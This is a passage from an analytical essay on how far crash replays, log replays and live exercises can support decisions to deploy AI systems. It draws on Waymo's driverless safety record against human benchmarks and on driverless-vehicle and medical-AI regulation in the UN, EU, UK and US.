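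AI can also make attacks cheaper. OpenSec cites an experiment in which AI agents produced more than 40 working pieces of attack code for about $30 to $50. If the cost of an attack falls tenfold, the threshold in the example falls from £100,000 to £10,000, which is below its level before the defender had AI.

This objection applies less to fixing old flaws than to reading logs. Once programmers have repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, no attacker can use that flaw, whatever they would have done next. According to a statement that LWN, a Linux news site, published in April 2026, attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw, but if AI makes all such flaws easy to find, defenders can find them too. That seems right for software whose owners install repairs quickly, but attackers can use the same AI to search software whose owners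 don't.

Researchers can make a log replay a little more adversarial by removing evidence that a careful attacker would not have left. Wu and colleagues deleted the security alerts from their logs to imitate an attack that existing detectors had missed. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.26 to 0.21, and from 0.25 to 0.18 when it had to search the full 44 days of logs. But the researchers chose what to remove, and a real attacker might evade detection in other ways.

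A stored log also can't show what happens after the AI acts. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes an AI defender that can end a user's session or isolate a machine from the network, which it can only do on a running network. One of its rules cuts off connections to an address known to belong to the attacker. That rule would work in a rerun of the same attack but not against an attacker who used a new address.

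In a live exercise, skilled people attack a working network, with permission, while the AI helps to defend it. The attackers can see what fails and try again, so this is the most direct test of whether the defence still works when they adapt. But exercises are expensive, so there are few of them. If the defenders stop 18 out of 20 attacks, their true success rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The result also depends on how skilled the attackers are and how much time they have. Replays are much cheaper and can be repeated exactly, so they are better for comparing two versions of the same software.

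An exercise can also test the claim that AI makes a network take more work to attack. Organisers could randomly assign equally skilled teams to attack a network defended by people alone or by people with AI, and record how long each team takes to break in. If teams need one day against people alone and four days against people with AI, the AI has added three days of work for the attackers, even if every team gets in eventually.

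## Whether a replay can support a decision to deploy

An engineer who reruns an old crash to look for bugs needs much less from the replay than a regulator deciding whether to allow a car to drive with nobody in it. If the replay is misleading, the engineer wastes a few hours, but the regulator may let a dangerous car onto the road. The table lists five decisions that a replay might inform.

| Decision | What has to be true | Evidence needed besides the replay |
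|---|---|---|
| Finding faults during development | The reconstruction is roughly faithful | A check that each failure is real |
| Permitting a limited trial | The reconstruction is faithful, and people behave roughly as modelled | Supervision and a cap on the trial's size, to contain new failures |
| Mandating a warning device | The cases are representative, people act on the warning, and false alarms do little harm | Response rates, and alarm rates in ordinary operation |
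| Approving unsupervised operation | All of the above, and new failures are rare | Ordinary operation in bulk, tests with broken parts, monitoring afterwards |
| Claiming superiority to humans | All five premises | Rates of harm in real use, beside a matched human rate |

During development, a system's failure in a replay is worth investigating even if the case is unusual and nobody knows how a person would have handled it. A pass is less informative, especially if engineers have already tuned the software on the same cases.

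A limited trial exists partly to find AI-specific failures, so we can't expect the developer to have ruled them out beforehand. The trial therefore needs safeguards against them, such as a safety driver, a doctor who makes the final decision, or a fleet so small that even a bad system would do little harm.

A warning device is easy to compare with people, because the same crew would be flying with or without it. Its benefit depends on how crews respond, as with the FAA's terrain-warning mandate. Simulator sessions can measure the response of crews who don't know an alarm is coming, and recordings of ordinary flights can show how often the device would give a false alarm.

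When an AI system runs unsupervised, no person is there to catch a new failure. A regulator therefore needs evidence of how the system performs in situations that people handle well. The law determines whether the system must also perform better than a person.

Using a replay to claim that a system is safer than human drivers requires all five premises, but a developer with enough real driving data can base the claim on crash rates instead. That comparison would still depend on which human drivers are used and whether the roads and reporting rules were the same for both.

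### How the road record compares with the replay

Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) comes from 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. Waymo's researchers have also published the method and a comparison covering 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed journal.

The most useful outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) that covers about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

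| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury (Waymo's data) | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo's data) | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's data) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Crash worth reporting to police (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
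| Injury (IIHS) | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals in the first three rows include random variation in Waymo's crash counts but no uncertainty in the human rates. The serious-injury row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had 58.

Waymo also sorts its injury crashes by type, so we can compare them with the Chandler replay. The middle column is the total of the runs with Waymo as initiator and as responder.

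| Type of crash | Avoided in the Chandler replay | Injury crashes on the road: expected from humans, and Waymo's | Reduction on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 (93%) | 404 and 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93 and 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 72 and 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 65 and 9 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 (40%) | 169 and 88 | 48% |

The pattern is very similar. In both, the software does worst in front-to-rear crashes, where another driver often hits the car from behind. Applying the replay's success rates to the 803 injury crashes expected from human drivers in these five categories leaves about 130, a reduction of 84%. The actual number was 121, a reduction of 85%.

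This is encouraging for replays, but the close match is partly luck. Most of the predicted crashes come from the front-to-rear row, which has only five replayed cases. Allowing for chance in that row alone, the forecast could have been anywhere from 77% to 93%. The replay also used fatal crashes, while the road record counts crashes with any injury. Some errors may also have cancelled out, since the replay left out new failures but assumed that the other driver never reacted.

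Head-on crashes don't fit the pattern. The software avoided all three in the replay, but on the road Waymo had 9 in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected from human drivers. That difference is not statistically significant. Sideswipes can't be compared because the Chandler table has no category for them. On the road, Waymo had 12 injury crashes from sideways contact between vehicles, compared with 68 expected from human drivers.

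### Why the evidence on deaths is still thin

The national death rate was 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. Over Waymo's distance, that gives

271.3 million × 1.02 / 100 million ≈ 2.8 deaths

An AI as deadly as the average driver would cover that distance without a death about 6% of the time (e^−2.8), so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the usual 95% confidence standard.

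The national rate covers all kinds of road, including rural highways and freeways, and it counts deaths rather than the vehicles involved. Teoh and colleagues' figures are closer to what we need. In Waymo's cities, away from freeways, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes, an average human driver would have two or fewer over the same distance about 6% of the time by chance. The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars over 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance.

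With counts this small, a single ambiguous case can decide the result. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026, after the period covered. A car hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. A rule that counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo would include this one, although a human driver in the Waymo's place might have done no better.

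Waymo cites the Chandler replay to help fill this gap, which is reasonable if the replay is meant to show only the software's potential. The 95% reduction in serious injuries and deaths is stronger evidence, although most of the 58 crashes expected from human drivers would have caused serious injuries rather than deaths.

### Who produced the figures, and what analysts question

Waymo supplies the mileage, chooses the human benchmark and publishes the comparison. It takes the crash counts from reports that federal law requires, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. But other developers publish little or no mileage, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, and Waymo's results don't show how safe its competitors are.

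In 2024, researchers from companies, insurers and universities agreed on a standard for judging such comparisons. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) sets out 15 recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE). Four of its 15 authors worked for Waymo and two for Cruise, then a rival. Two of the three IIHS researchers who later checked Waymo's record also helped write the checklist, so they had already worked with Waymo employees. The IIHS study did, however, use its own method and its own human benchmark.

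The checklist's first recommendation is to make the crash and mileage data compatible. This matters in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and adds them to its count. It also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars mostly drive. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Waymo researchers (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), reports that the adjustment for location raised the expected crash rate in San Francisco by more than 30% after the commercial launch. Together, the two adjustments would raise 1.27 only to about 2.4. Most of the remaining gap presumably exists because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including its suburbs.

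The choice of comparison changes the size of Waymo's advantage but doesn't reverse it. In San Francisco, Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes by its own comparison and 76% fewer by the IIHS one. For all crashes serious enough to report to the police, the IIHS reduction in San Francisco is only 35%.

The under-reporting correction makes a smaller difference. Without it, the human injury rate across all Waymo's cities falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to that rate falls from 82% to 74%.

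Another complication is that about half of the Waymo vehicles in the crashes IIHS counted were empty, and a crash with fewer people in it is less likely to injure someone. Of the empty cars, 81% were in crashes that damaged only property, compared with 55% of the occupied ones. The empty cars can't explain most of the benefit, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

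Under the checklist, researchers should also describe exactly which system they are evaluating. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constant changes to its software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions. Waymo replies that splitting the record by version would leave too few crashes in each part, and that recent miles make up more of the total because the fleet has grown. Nearly a fifth of the 271.3 million miles were driven from April to June 2026. Even so, an average over several years could hide a fault in a recent update.

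Two of the recommendations concern what can be concluded from the record. One is to keep conclusions within the study's design. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 82% figure was not evidence against the California regulator's decision in November to bar its cars from them. The other is to be careful about inferring performance in severe crashes from performance in mild ones, because the two may have different causes.

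### What regulators accept

Car regulators increasingly ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. The developer breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each. For a driverless taxi, the broad claim might be that it poses no unreasonable risk in Phoenix. One narrower claim would be that it copes with other people's dangerous driving, and a crash replay is good evidence for that. But the replay also depends on the claim that the simulator is accurate, which needs its own evidence from a test track. The claim that the car handles roadworks and school buses needs different tests.

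The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal for these rules. Under it, manufacturers must supply a safety case and run a safety management system to find and control risks. They must also test the vehicle virtually, on a track and on real roads, then monitor it in use. A crash replay would fit within the virtual testing.

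The drafts relied more on the safety case and monitoring than on tests with a pass mark, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of a March meeting. Developers can therefore use whatever evidence suits their system, but much then depends on the assessor's skill. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules but warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology" (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

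The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, initially for small production runs. The rules combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with track and road tests, and they allow simulation if the manufacturer shows that it is credible. The suggested target is one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this from driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. A manufacturer therefore has to use indirect evidence before launch.

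The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without them. These aims need different comparisons. Comparing the vehicles' crash rate with that of ordinary drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted, bears on the second aim. The first needs a model of a careful driver, including the speed such a driver would choose before any danger appears, which NIEON does not provide. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

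Federal regulators in the United States don't approve driving software before a company uses it. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards, and NHTSA investigates problems and oversees recalls afterwards. A company therefore doesn't have to give federal regulators a replay or safety case before deployment, although Waymo prepares a safety case before it releases a new version. States can require permits, as California does. The United States backed the UN framework, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. But a UN rule of this kind has no force in the United States until NHTSA adopts it through rulemaking.

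The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives replays more weight than the car regulators do. It has long accepted retrospective reader studies from developers of software that marks suspicious areas on scans. In these studies, radiologists read stored images with and without the AI, and the developer compares the results. The studies usually include a much higher share of patients with the disease than a clinic would see.

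A reader study avoids several weaknesses of rereading missed cancers. The same radiologists provide the human comparison, including healthy patients reveals false alarms, and real people decide whether to believe the software's marks. But the radiologists know that their decisions won't affect anyone, and they may look harder because disease is so common in the set. Such a study can justify letting hospitals use software as an aid, but it doesn't measure whether patients do better. For breast screening, measuring that took a randomised trial, MASAI. The FDA treats the reader study as one part of an application, alongside technical tests and instructions for use, but doesn't ask for the kind of safety case car regulators want.

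### The cost of waiting and the temptation to select

An estimated 16,750 people died on American roads in the first half of 2026, more than 90 a day. If an AI really is safer, each year spent collecting proof means more deaths. Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state road safety offices, complained that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record (Colorado Department of Transportation's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing a slightly safer system early prevented more harm than waiting years for a much better one.

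The argument that delaying deployment leads to avoidable deaths is strong only for large fleets. A thousand taxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year cover 50 million miles, over which human drivers would cause about half a death. Delaying the fleet by a year would therefore lead to at most half an avoidable death, while deploying a system twice as deadly as human drivers would add about half a death. Both effects are small, and the main value of the first thousand cars is what we learn from them about the next hundred thousand. The possible deaths from delay are a good reason to start a well-monitored trial soon, but not to skip it.

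Opponents of relying on replays point out that the developer usually picks the cases, runs the simulator and decides what to publish. This can mislead even when the developer is honest. Suppose an AI would avoid 75% of crashes in the long run, and its developer replays five separate sets of 40 crashes. The best of the five sets will score about 83% on average, by chance alone. A developer who publishes only that set, perhaps because its crashes were the best documented, overstates the result by about eight percentage points even though every simulation was correct. Choosing among kinds of crash can change the score even more. The automatic braking system that Olleja and colleagues tested scored from 84% to 97%, depending on where the cases came from.

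A company can skew data from real driving too, by choosing when to stop counting or which human drivers to use as a benchmark. Waymo's researchers acknowledge this in *Building Scientific Consensus* and recommend publishing benchmarks in advance, justifying the period covered and giving independent researchers access to the data. They also call real driving data the "gold standard", which ranks it above their own replays.

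### Safeguards

Before running a replay, the developer should publish the rule for choosing cases, the exclusions and the scoring method. Waymo's Chandler replay used every fatal crash in one city over ten years, which left little room for picking easy cases. But an outsider would also want to know whether Waymo had tried other cities first. Registering the plan publicly in advance, as is done for medical trials, would settle that.

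**Outsiders should do the reconstruction.** Waymo's contractors in Chandler did not know what their work was for. A stronger safeguard would be for an independent body to keep the cases secret and run the developer's software on them. This would also stop engineers from tuning the software to the test.

The developer records which version of the software it tested and deploys that version. After a major update, the developer has to run the replay again, preferably with some new cases.

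A useful publication lists every case, including those in which the AI crashed, and gives the margin by which it avoided a crash in the others. Teoh and colleagues found that results are hard to check when companies withhold details. Nearly all the federal incident descriptions they read were at least partly blacked out, and some were blacked out entirely.

A regulator can approve deployment in stages and set a stopping rule by deciding beforehand what result allows the fleet to grow. For example, at Waymo's human benchmark rate, drivers would have about 19 injury crashes in 5 million miles. The regulator might let a new fleet expand only if it has 10 or fewer over that distance.

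| The AI's true injury-crash rate | Chance that it may expand |
|---|---|
| The same as human drivers | 2% |
| Half the human rate | 65% |
| Waymo's reported rate | 99.9% |

This rule would rarely approve a system no better than people, but it would also reject a third of systems twice as safe. Those systems could drive another 5 million miles and try again, as long as the regulator allowed for the extra attempt when setting the limit.

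No such rule can work for deaths, because human drivers would cause only about 0.05 deaths in 5 million miles. For rare but serious harms, the regulator has to act on warning signs instead. California's Department of Motor Vehicles did this when it barred Waymo from freeways. It had already restricted Waymo's freeway driving after incidents in May, and the company had made corrections. Then on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and the department declared the freeway service an "imminent hazard". The restrictions will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

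Waymo could begin by running the corrected software on its own sensor recordings of those closures. If a car still drove in, the correction would have failed. If every car stayed out, Waymo would still need to test the software at closures with different layouts, because the corrections it made after May did not prevent the incidents in November.
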